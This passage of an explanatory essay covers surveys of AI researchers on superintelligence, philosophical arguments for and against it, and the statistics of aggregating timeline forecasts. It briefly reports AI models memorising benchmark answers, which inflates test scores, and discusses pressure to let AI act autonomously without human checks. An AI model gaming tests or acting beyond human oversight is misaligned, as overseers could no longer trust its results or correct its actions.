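The phrase "current approaches" is also ambiguous. By the time the survey results came out, OpenAI's latest models were spending extra time working through a problem before answering. Landymore treats this as an alternative to scaling, but a respondent could just as well have counted it as a current approach, since it uses a similar network and more computing power. The phrase also referred to the methods of 2024 and early 2025, so the answers don't cover any different method invented since then.

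The panel's clearest statement about what is possible is in a different chapter, on embodied AI, and got much less attention. That chapter, chaired by the computer scientist Alan Mackworth, covers machines that act in the physical world, where the 2021 panel thought AI might be stuck. According to the chapter, nobody could yet build such a machine with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, but researchers might have some or most of the building blocks. There seemed so far to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to reaching human level "or beyond". Mackworth had also been on the sceptical panel of 2009.

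### Disagreement since then

International bodies have mostly recorded the disagreement without trying to settle it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, acknowledges that opinions differ on when AGI will come and whether it will come at all.

O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking researchers for predictions is a mistake. They say it treats scientists as having special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. They prefer AAAI's survey, which they say asked researchers to reflect on their own field. But that survey's conclusion that "scaling is unlikely to produce AGI" is also a prediction, and it is vaguer than a date.

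O'Donovan and colleagues' own survey, from summer 2024, drew 4,260 usable responses. Asked what one thing most worried them about AI, only 3% of respondents named existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. O'Donovan and colleagues take this to indicate that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology rather than as potential superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because a researcher who is certain that superintelligence will arrive in 2070, or who expects it to be safe, may well be more worried about misinformation today.

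### Why the panels sound so different

The panels appear to disagree mostly because they answered different questions. The 2016 Stanford report and the Asilomar panel are the best comparison because they were only four months apart, and AI can hardly have changed much in that time. Stanford's panel found no imminent threat, and all nine members of the Asilomar panel said that superintelligence was possible. Someone could hold both opinions without contradiction.

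The year also matters, though probably less than it first appears. In 2009 Selman co-chaired a panel that was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, and in 2017 he said that superintelligence would happen. But he still had doubts about runaway AI in 2015, and by his own account it was the sense of urgency that had changed.

Views shifted more between 2021 and 2025. The 2021 panel thought general AI still lacked some basic ingredients. Henry Kautz, who chaired the 2025 panel's chapter on factual accuracy, told Gizmodo that general AI had "started to work" quite suddenly, with chatbots such as ChatGPT. He also said that most people, including AI researchers, underestimate the best systems because their impressions are a year or two out of date. If he is right, a panel report that takes most of a year to write will tend to be behind the technology by the time it is published.

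Of the influences on a panel's conclusions, membership is the hardest to measure. Both AAAI panels and the 2016 Stanford panel drew on overlapping groups of established, mostly academic computer scientists, while the Asilomar panel consisted largely of people associated with the Future of Life Institute. Only Russell and Selman were on both the Asilomar panel and AAAI's 2025 panel. Each convener may have got the sort of answer that its choice of members made likely. But the conveners also asked different questions, and none put the same question to two differently chosen groups, so we can't separate the effect of membership from the effect of the question.

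## What are the arguments for and against the possibility of superintelligence?

At Asilomar, nine people agreed that superintelligence is possible, but they answered within seconds and had no time to explain why. Philosophers and computer scientists have given their reasons elsewhere. Most arguments in favour start from the human brain. Several of the arguments against are meant to show that nobody can build a machine like the brain, which is a slightly different question, because a superintelligence wouldn't have to resemble a person.

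### The brain as a physical object

The usual argument that superintelligence is possible, made by the Future of Life Institute, is that brains are matter that computes and no known law of physics forbids a more intelligent arrangement. The existence of people shows that human-level intelligence is physically possible, and Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to come close to an upper limit. Data centres also don't have to fit inside a skull or run on about 20 watts, as brains do.

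Chalmers gives two arguments that human-level AI is possible. The first, from emulation, is that if the brain is a machine and we can eventually simulate it closely enough to roughly reproduce its behavior, then we can have human-level AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Chalmers admits, though, that evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck. We can't infer how much from our own existence, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to ask the question.

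Neither argument provides a method for building superintelligence. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make this point against a stronger version of the emulation argument, which relies on the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle that a universal computer (a quantum one, if necessary) can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. They reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that simulating a brain perfectly would require the equations and starting state of some 10²⁶ particles, plus the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody could measure all that. But this detail would be needed only to copy a particular brain exactly, not to build an intelligent machine, just as aircraft designers didn't need to know the position of every molecule in a bird.

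A person could also deny that the brain is a machine. If something non-physical helps produce our behaviour, and we can't reproduce it, human-level AI may be impossible. Chalmers, who has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is non-physical, sees little evidence for this stronger claim but doesn't consider the matter closed.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose reached a similar conclusion from a theorem of Kurt Gödel's. For any consistent system of formal rules that can handle basic arithmetic, there is a true statement that the rules can't prove. Lucas and Penrose argued that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, so the mathematician's mind can't be such a system. The standard reply is that the mathematician knows only that if the system is consistent, the statement is true, and a machine can prove that too. To know that the statement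 itself is true, mathematicians would have to know that the rules behind their own reasoning are consistent, and they don't. Chalmers adds that Penrose traces our supposed advantage to a physical process in the brain, which engineers might be able to build into a machine. So at most, the argument rules out a computer with all of a human mind's abilities. It doesn't rule out other artificial minds, or an ordinary computer that outperforms people at physics, law or nearly all of mathematics.

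### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers argued in 2010 that human-level AI would arrive within centuries, AI+ (a machine more intelligent than any human) within decades after that, and superintelligence, which he calls AI++, within decades of AI+. He attached the condition "absent defeaters" to all three predictions.

The step to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction reliably creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers notes that people can't easily improve it to get more intelligent children. More accurate brain emulation wouldn't help much either, because a perfect emulation of an average brain would still have average intelligence. Ordinary programs and learning methods, however, nearly always leave room for improvement. To reject this step, someone would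 have to accept quite a coincidence, either that human intelligence is at or near a peak or that our ability to create intelligence runs out at exactly our own level. Chess and Go programs went straight past the best human players, although those are narrow skills.

The step to superintelligence is less well supported. Chalmers assumes that a more intelligent designer can design a proportionately more intelligent machine. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, and superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, reaching it would take 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence would level off about 21% above where it started, which is enough for AI+ but far short of superintelligence.

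Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, though he doubts that they would set in so soon. He argues that small differences between people seem to make large differences to what they design. Alan Turing designed a computer, for example, while the average person has designed nothing of importance. This is weak evidence, since Turing also had other people's ideas to build on. It also isn't clear what "10% more intelligent" means. Chalmers concedes that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, so it matters that the scale fits our ordinary idea of intelligence.

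If the assumption is false, the argument for an intelligence explosion fails, but superintelligence could still be possible. People could keep improving the machines, as they do now.

Chalmers thinks disinclination and active prevention are more likely than disasters to stop superintelligence from being developed. Both depend on what people and machines choose to do rather than on what is technically possible. Machines might decline to design their successors because we had built them to decline or because they had nothing to gain from it. When Chalmers discussed a government ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States wouldn't impose one, for fear that a foreign power would develop superintelligence first.

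### Speed, copies and memory

A machine only as intelligent as a person would still have some advantages. If it ran a thousand times faster, it could do a year's thinking in less than nine hours. It could keep a whole library in memory, while people can keep only a few things in mind at once. And once one machine had learned a profession, its owners could copy it. In *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019), the transcript of a debate with Chalmers, the philosopher Daniel Dennett says that AIs have a certain invulnerability that humans don't, because they can be backed up and copied.

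This might not amount to superintelligence. Chalmers distinguishes speed from intelligence, so by his definition a fast human-level machine is still human-level. A mediocre physicist given a thousand years might never have thought of relativity. Bostrom doesn't count companies as superintelligent because they aren't single intellects, and a million copies working together resemble a company. Even so, such machines could do research, including AI research, far faster than people can. Chalmers similarly argues that a large increase in speed could partly offset diminishing returns.

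Even a thousandfold speed-up gains very little on the kind of problem that Selman described. Copies also need hardware, so if the first human-level machine filled a data centre, nobody would be running a million of them the next week. The argument from speed and copying also assumes that human-level AI can be built, so it can't persuade anyone who thinks otherwise.

### Dennett's bridge

When Chalmers and Dennett debated in Brooklyn on 9 March 2019, they largely agreed that superintelligence is possible. Dennett began by saying that he disagreed with almost nothing in Chalmers's opening remarks, but he objected to how much philosophers make of the word "possible". He said that it's possible to build a bridge across the Atlantic, but that nobody will do it in a thousand years because it would cost too much and be a foolish project.

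His best-known line from that evening, "we're not going to see it", was about conscious AI. He argued that we already have plenty of conscious agents and that the ones we made would not be as good. He wanted "smart tools" rather than artificial colleagues, and feared that people would hand important decisions to systems that were neither conscious nor superintelligent. He also estimated that IBM's Watson was less than one percent of an intelligent, conscious AI, and that turning it into one would take many person-centuries of work.

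Chalmers didn't expect superintelligence within 50 years, but he doubited that people would settle for AI that was only a tool. Tesla's navigation software first showed drivers a route, and later gained a button that let the car follow it. Armies and stock traders would have much stronger reasons to let AI act without waiting for slower humans. Dennett agreed that market pressure was a real problem, and said that if it led to truly autonomous AI, as Chalmers expected, the future would be very bad.

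The bridge comparison works less well for superintelligence than for conscious machines. Nobody needs an Atlantic bridge because ships and planes already do its job, and Dennett could say that nobody needs conscious machines because people already do their job. Nothing existing can substitute for a superintelligence, which could by definition do things that no person can.

Dennett argues that nobody is likely to build such a machine, but his objection hardly applies to machines that outperform people without resembling them. In a question sent in for the event, Stuart Russell asked whether a program could be extremely competent without being conscious, and Dennett agreed that very intelligent systems needn't be conscious in any interesting way. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require consciousness, and a machine that only gave advice could meet it.

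### More than one kind of intelligence

In 2017 the writer Kevin Kelly and the AI researcher François Chollet separately argued that talk of superintelligence is based on the mistaken idea that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep increasing. Kelly pointed out that squirrels can remember where they put thousands of nuts, which no human can do. Chollet argued that every intelligence is specialised for certain problems, and that what people achieve depends heavily on their surroundings, including their language, tools and colleagues. He concluded that a better brain alone would achieve much less than we imagine. He also argued that science is already a self-improving system, and that it has progressed at a roughly steady rate despite an enormous increase in the number of scientists.

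This criticism is still popular. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams (2026) argues that fears about AI rest on intuitions about a word with no technical definition, and proposes reasoning about the difficulty of problems instead.

Superintelligence doesn't require a single scale of intelligence, though Kelly and Chollet are probably right that no such scale exists. Suppose there are fifty separate mental abilities and no sensible way to combine them into one score. A machine far better than the best humans at nearly all fifty would still fit Bostrom's definition, which is based on performance in virtually every field.

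Chalmers also restated his argument without the word "intelligence". This version requires one ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming, since a better programmer can write a program that programs better still. It also requires the abilities we care about, such as scientific reasoning, to improve along with that one. He says it is an open question whether they would. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, but the same needn't be true of machines.

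The claim that abilities have limits is also true in some cases. A careful ten-year-old already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so nobody can play it better. But the objection holds only if people are similarly close to the limit in science, engineering, strategy and most other fields, and there's little reason to think they are. Chollet's point about the steady pace of science is better evidence, but it concerns how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI rather than whether it can exist.

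Critics who think comparisons of intelligence are meaningless are arguing that superintelligence is logically impossible. Without that claim, the objection is about how likely superintelligence is and how suddenly it would arrive. Neither version of the objection rules out machines that outperform people in unfamiliar ways. Kelly expected many kinds of artificial mind that think differently from us.

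### Can mathematics describe a mind?

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, go much further than Dennett or Kelly. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019), they argued that there can be no mathematical model of how people behave in conversation. They reasoned that computers can only run mathematical models and that an AGI would have to converse like a human, so there can be no AGI. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025), now in its second edition, applies the same reasoning to human intelligence as a whole.

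Landgrebe and Smith regard both the brain and its environment as complex systems, which never settle into equilibrium and keep changing in ways that depend on context. Such systems are "non-ergodic", which roughly means that what happens to one case over time doesn't match the average over many cases. They give the example of a repeated gamble that multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so 100 rounds turn $100 into about $13,000 on average. But a typical player, who wins 50 rounds and loses 50, ends up with about 52 cents. A few extremely lucky players account for the high average.

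Landgrebe and Smith see a related problem in machine learning. A model that performs well on past data is guaranteed to perform well on future data only if both follow the same statistical pattern. They argue that human life never follows a fixed pattern, so no amount of training data is enough.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and colleague of Smith's at Buffalo, replied in detail in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He says Landgrebe and Smith claim that no mathematics for complex systems exists, but their evidence supports only the claim that none is known. Turing proved that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof, and rely partly on the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher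 claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. That would be very hard, but the invention of calculus shows that revolutions in mathematics can happen.

Rapaport also replies that AGI doesn't need a perfect model of anything. People manage with very incomplete models of the world, and a self-driving car only has to be safer than human drivers. *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) itself says that a machine can emulate a mind only partially, just as a forecast partially emulates the weather. This comparison weakens their argument, because weather forecasts are far better than what a person could predict by looking at the sky.

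According to Rapaport, the book also claimed that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network that responds appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. He observes that ChatGPT arguably does respond appropriately, whether or not it understands what it is told. Landgrebe and Smith now count language models among the partial models they accept.

They are also unimpressed by AI's test scores. OpenAI examined 138 problems that one of its strong models had often failed in a popular programming test. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and signs that several companies' models had memorised some of the answers. Memorised answers make a score too high, but some of the flawed problems rejected correct solutions, which makes it too low.

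Landgrebe and Smith say that AGI is mathematically impossible, but they give reasons only for thinking that it isn't technically possible with known methods if it requires a full model of a human being. Their point about a changing environment would apply to any machine, even one unlike a human. But people also learn from the past and then face a future that differs from it, so if that prevented general intelligence, we wouldn't have it either. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they can't say that people manage it by non-physical means.

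### The Ingenia Theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists, offer a formal proof that learning from data could not, in a realistic amount of time, produce a program that behaves like a human. They accept that such a program could exist in principle, because they agree that thinking is a form of computation.

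They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, no bigger than her computer's memory allows, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

In this definition, s is a situation that takes up to n bits to describe, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those that a human might show in that situation. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of a blind guess. If 5 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, a blind guess succeeds 0.5% of the time. Ingenia's program must beat a blind guess by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as situations become more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia doesn't have to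 succeed every time, but her chance of success can't shrink faster than that either.

Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this task is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n. The proof assumes, as nearly all computer scientists do, that a large class of hard problems has no fast general solution. They start from an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver is given pairs of inputs and outputs, with a guarantee that either some small, fast program predicts the outputs perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and must say which is true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this puzzle is intractable.

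Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could run it several times on data from the puzzle and test the resulting programs on fresh examples. If any program clearly beat chance, the data must be of the predictable kind, and if none did, they almost certainly weren't. This would solve the puzzle quickly, but the puzzle has no fast solution, so her learning method can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human until someone tests it properly.

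Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the mistake is in the data. Ingenia's method can solve the puzzle only if it works on any data that a fast program could generate, including data as thoroughly scrambled as a coded message. But to build a human-like AI, it has to work only on human behaviour, which is full of structure. For example, someone predicting a chess player's next move can start by ruling out every illegal one. A proof that no method works on all data of the first kind therefore doesn't show that no method can work on human behaviour.

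Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing situations and behaviours with photographs and labels. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no machine can learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known collection. Neural networks have done that since 2012. The proof would even show that machines can't learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the real task is at least as hard as the one they analyzed, because they gave Ingenia ideal conditions. Guerzhoy replies that they made her task easier in some ways but may have made it harder in another, by requiring her method to work on every kind of data.

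People can encrypt messages with a secret random key, so some human behaviour really is as unpredictable as a code, but this does little to repair the proof. No machine could learn to predict the encrypted messages without the key, but no other person could predict them either, so predicting them is hardly a test of human-level intelligence. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning human-like behaviour is feasible, only that the proof leaves the question open. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable.

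Even if repaired, the theorem would address only one sense of "possible", namely whether engineers can build human-like AI by learning from examples of human behaviour. It wouldn't rule out other kinds of superintelligence, because it counts a response as correct only if a human might have given it. By that standard, a machine that solved a problem no human could solve would have made a mistake.

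## How does a survey turn many guesses into one date?

Arguments about whether superintelligence is possible don't give a date, so people mostly turn to surveys for one. A common choice is the 2023 ESPAI, which gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. Of the 2,778 researchers surveyed, 1,714 answered this question, and about half of those gave probabilities instead of years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%, so it's possible that nobody wrote 2047.

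### Finding and inviting the researchers

Grace and colleagues invited everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, IJCAI and AAAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Because they followed a fixed rule, they couldn't favour people whose opinions they already knew. The rule also gives a student with one co-written paper the same weight as a famous professor, and it leaves out company researchers who don't publish.

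The team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the addresses didn't work. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", because a message about superintelligence or human extinction might have attracted people with strong views on those subjects. Recipients could still find out more, because the emails named some of the organisers and linked to earlier rounds of the survey.

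AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a test of whether paying people would raise the response rate. The organisers put the addresses in random order, then offered $50 to the first 1,003 people and nothing to the next 1,003. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everybody, including the unpaid group. The survey took a median of 16 minutes. About 15% of those contacted took part, and they may differ from the other 85%.

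### Three points per person

Each respondent saw only part of the questionnaire because software assigned most questions at random. As a result, 1,714 people gave usable answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL, while each of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, got around 250 estimates. AI Impacts reports in its *FAQ* that on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, in response to some critics who thought the smaller numbers meant people had skipped questions. Because the assignment was random, the people who got a given question should resemble the respondents as a whole, apart from chance differences.

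The software also divided respondents between two ways of asking about dates, and each person kept the same one throughout to avoid confusion. In the fixed-probabilities framing, people said how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years framing, they gave the chance that HLMI would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. For other milestones the longest period was 50 years, a mismatch that began as a mistake in an earlier round and that the organisers kept so that they could compare the rounds.

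With either wording, a respondent gives three points on a probability curve. The wording affects the answers a good deal, though in principle it shouldn't, since both versions ask about the same belief. Neither is obviously right, so Grace and colleagues use both and combine the answers.

About 200 people gave probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible because a machine that has arrived within 10 years has also arrived within 20. On other questions, some of these people gave three probabilities that added up to 100%, which suggests that they had misunderstood the format. Grace and colleagues threw these answers out, along with incomplete ones, which removed at most 8% of the 17,793 answers about dates. They corrected other answers, such as changing "2033" to 10 when the question asked for a number of years, and replacing "never" with 100,000,000 years.

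### Fitting a curve

There is no direct way to average one person's "30% within 20 years" with another person's "50% within 35 years". To combine them, Grace and colleagues needed a complete curve for each person, from which they could read off a probability for any year. They used a gamma distribution, in which the chance of arrival around t years from now is proportional to

tᵏ⁻¹ e^(−t/θ)

Adding up these chances from today to year t gives the probability that the machine will have arrived by then. The scale, θ, stretches or squeezes the curve along the time axis. The shape, k, determines how the chance of arrival in a given year changes over time if the machine hasn't arrived yet. If k is 1, this yearly chance stays constant, and the curve is called exponential. For example, someone with an exponential curve who sees a 50% chance of arrival within 10 years sees a 6.7% chance in the first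 year, and the same in each later year if it hasn't happened yet. The yearly chance starts at zero and grows if k is above 1, and starts high and shrinks if k is below 1.

A gamma curve can't represent every belief. It has at most one peak, so it can't represent the belief that today's methods will either succeed within ten years or fail completely, with a new idea taking another century. It also implies a 100% chance that HLMI will eventually arrive, so it doesn't fit the view that HLMI may never come.

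Suppose a researcher gives a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 60, but writes "never" for 90%. This implies that the researcher sees more than a 10% chance that it will never happen. The best-fitting gamma curve passes through the first two points and reaches 90% after roughly 135 years. The curve therefore leaves out the researcher's doubt, even though the organisers recorded "never" as 100,000,000 years.

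Fitting a curve can also distort less exotic answers. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, k and θ, so it can match any two points but usually not three. Grace and colleagues chose the values that minimized the sum of the squared errors in probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that when no curve fits well, this method tends to match two points almost perfectly and miss the third badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The squared error is the same as for a change from 50% to 59.98%, but here the chance of a later arrival falls from one in ten to one in 5,000.

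Adamczewski recommends a different measure of error, the log loss. If p is the person's stated probability and q is the curve's, the log loss for one point is

−[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

This grows very large when a curve assigns nearly 100% probability to an outcome that the person doubted. By an informal estimate, the squared-error method produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of respondents.

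### Averaging the curves

Grace and colleagues combined the curves by taking the mean probability for each year, which isn't the same as averaging people's dates.

Ann, Ben and Cal put their 50% dates at 10, 20 and 100 years from now, and each has an exponential curve. If a person's 50% date is m years away, their probability of arrival within t years is

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

The averaged curve reaches 50% when the three probabilities add up to 1.5, which happens when

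2^(−t/10) + 2^(−t/20) + 2^(−t/100) = 1.5

There is no neat formula for t, but trial and error gives about 23.2 years.

| | 50% date | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 23.2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 years | 75% | 80% |
| Ben | 20 years | 50% | 55% |
| Cal | 100 years | 13% | 15% |
| Mean | 43 years | 46% | 50% |

So a survey of the same three people could report three different dates. The median of their dates is 20 years away, which is Ben's answer. The mean is about 43 years away and depends mostly on Cal's answer. The averaged curve gives about 23 years. Someone who trusted Ann, Ben and Cal equally, and had no other information, should think there is a 50% chance of arrival by then.

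Suppose Cal answers "never", and the organisers enter 100,000,000 years. The median is still 20 years, but the mean jumps to 33 million years. The averaged curve crosses 50% at about 29 years, so Cal's answer delays the headline date by only six years. The curve then levels off just below 67%, because only Ann's and Ben's answers contribute to it, and it won't reach 80% for millions of years. A 50% date can therefore look ordinary even if a third of the respondents think the event will never happen.

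Something like this happens in the real data. Adamczewski reports that among people asked how many years it would take for FAOL to become 50% likely, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was 784,000 years. About 390 people got this version of the question, so three answers of "never" are enough to produce a mean that large.

The averaged curve can also give an earlier date than the median. Among respondents who stated years for HLMI, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years, but the averaged curve crossed 50% after 17. The average depends on how far each person's probability for a given year is above or below 50%, so people who are nearly certain of an early arrival can outweigh a larger number who mildly doubt it.

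### What the 2024 reanalysis changed

AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced Adamczewski's report in December 2024, along with new code that anyone can run. The earlier analysis required running a collection of files by hand in an undocumented order. Adamczewski analyzed the same 2023 answers in different ways.

The combined result barely changed when Adamczewski tried the log loss, two other standard families of curves, and a flexible kind of curve that always passes through all three of a person's points. This is a little surprising, given how bad some of the individual fits were, and Adamczewski admits to not fully understanding it. Most of the gamma fits were acceptable, which probably explains much of this.

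The method of combining the curves mattered much more. Adamczewski took the median probability for each year instead of the mean. With Ann, Ben and Cal, this gives Ben's curve throughout. It reaches 50% after 20 years and 90% after 66, whereas the averaged curve takes about 175 years to reach 90% because Cal's low probabilities pull it down. The same pattern appears in the survey data for HLMI, FAOL and all four individual occupations. The median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it, so it appears to show less uncertainty about when the event will happen.

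A more confident curve isn't obviously better. If a substantial minority expects a very late date, taking the median mostly discards their doubt, which the mean would keep. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it partly for convenience. Unlike the mean, the median gives the same result whether one takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability.

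A third method, the geometric mean of odds, gives more weight to extreme opinions. If two people say 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean only falls to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of their odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. Adamczewski couldn't use this method for the survey as a whole, because in nearly every year many of the fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100%, and a single such curve can pull the result to the same extreme.

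Adamczewski's other large change was to merge the questions about tasks and occupations, giving each equal weight.

| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (tasks), original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL (occupations), original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Grace and colleagues published 2116 as the 50% date for FAOL. The table uses Adamczewski's recalculation.)

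The move from 2047 to 2073 comes mainly from the merger, since Adamczewski's method gives nearly the same 50% dates as the original when applied to each question separately. The merger can't explain the 80% date, because both of the original curves are still below 80% in 2103 and their average must be too. The switch to the median made that date earlier.

Adamczewski merged the questions so that readers could no longer pick the date they liked. Of 20 academic works that cited the survey, six gave only the HLMI result, one gave both, and none gave only the much later FAOL result. But the merger makes sense only if HLMI and FAOL describe the same event. If respondents understood them as different events, the merged date of 2073 isn't a forecast of either. Adamczewski has only "moderate" confidence in the merger. The report also advises against reducing the results to the 50% year if that can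 be avoided. A one-sentence summary could be that full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103.

### Simpler surveys and repeated panels

Müller and Bostrom avoided most of these choices. Their respondents picked a year between 2012 and 5000 for each of three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), or ticked a box marked "never". Müller and Bostrom reported the median year for each probability. The median for 50% was 2040, and the mean was 2081. This method would give 20 years for Ann, Ben and Cal.

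Calculating a median requires no assumptions about the shape of people's beliefs. But this method gives only three dates, so the survey can't provide the probability of HLMI by, say, 2060. The organisers also couldn't have included people who answered in probabilities rather than dates.

Müller and Bostrom's handling of "never" is also questionable. They left these answers out of the calculation, although a median can include them if they are placed after every stated year. Leaving them out makes little difference to the 50% date, for which only seven of 170 respondents chose "never", but 28 chose it for the 90% date. If all 170 answered that question, the median is about 60% of the way through the stated years, ranked from earliest to latest, rather than halfway. The published 90% date of 2075 is therefore probably somewhat too early as a summary of all respondents' opinions.

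Another approach is to survey the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project that collects forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate).

LEAP also handles "never" better. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists in April and May 2026 first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year they expected this to happen if it does. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

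The experts' median answers were 80% for the probability and 2050 for the year. Someone who gave exactly those answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%, so it would be a mistake to quote the result as a 50% chance by 2050. Their overall chance would reach 50% when the conditional probability reached 62.5%. The experts' median year for a conditional probability of 75% was 2065, so the date would be somewhere between 2050 and 2065. The question is also indirect, because it concerns what panelists will agree on. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first LEAP report after an error involving a question framed as a prediction about other people's judgments.

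A panel is useful mainly because it can show whether individuals have changed their minds. The ESPAI can't do this directly, because each round invites a new set of authors. It also grew from two venues to six between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues checked whether this mattered for HLMI, and found that the 50% dates given by authors from the original venues and authors from the new ones differed by only about three months. LEAP doesn't need this check when it follows the same people. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. The experts' average rose by only 0.2 points, but 15% of participants raised their forecasts by more than one point and 11% lowered theirs by as much. Two separate samples could have shown the change in the average, but not how many people had moved in each direction.

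### Why a narrow band doesn't mean agreement

Grace and colleagues' chart of the HLMI forecast has a thin shaded band around the averaged curve, labelled as a 95% confidence interval. The band shows how much the average might have differed if chance had produced a slightly different set of respondents, not the range that contains 95% of researchers' opinions. A computer draws a new sample of the same size from the actual respondents, allowing repeats, and averages their curves. It does this many times, and the band covers the middle 95% of the resulting averages.

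If 857 people gave HLMI a 0% chance by 2060 and another 857 gave it 100%, the average would be 50% and the band would run from about 48% to 52%, even though nobody gave an answer in that range. A similar split among the 461 people who answered in 2022 would give a band from about 45% to 55%. The band narrows as the sample grows, even if people disagree just as much. Grace and colleagues warn that their 2023 band is narrower than the 2022 one because more people answered, not because respondents' predictions had converged.

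The invented split is close to what Adamczewski found for FAOL. For 2080 and 2100, many respondents' curves are near 0% and many others are near 100%, so the average describes hardly anyone's view. Opinions on HLMI are less polarised but still very spread out. The median estimate of the chance of HLMI within 20 years was 30%, but 15% of respondents said 4% or less and another 15% said 75% or more.

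Adamczewski therefore replaced the confidence band with a shaded area covering the middle half of individual curves. In the merged forecast for 2048, that area stretches from 1% to 60%. An area covering 95% of the curves would fill almost the entire chart. Part of this spread comes from the questions, since some respondents were asked about tasks and others about occupations, and some gave years while others gave probabilities. They would probably have appeared to disagree somewhat less if everyone had received the same wording.

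## When do AI researchers expect human-level AI?

The largest survey of AI researchers, the 2023 ESPAI, gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts gave 2050 as their median year for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. People who specialise in forecasting AI mostly expect it much sooner. In November 2026, one group said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

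### From 1972 to 2019

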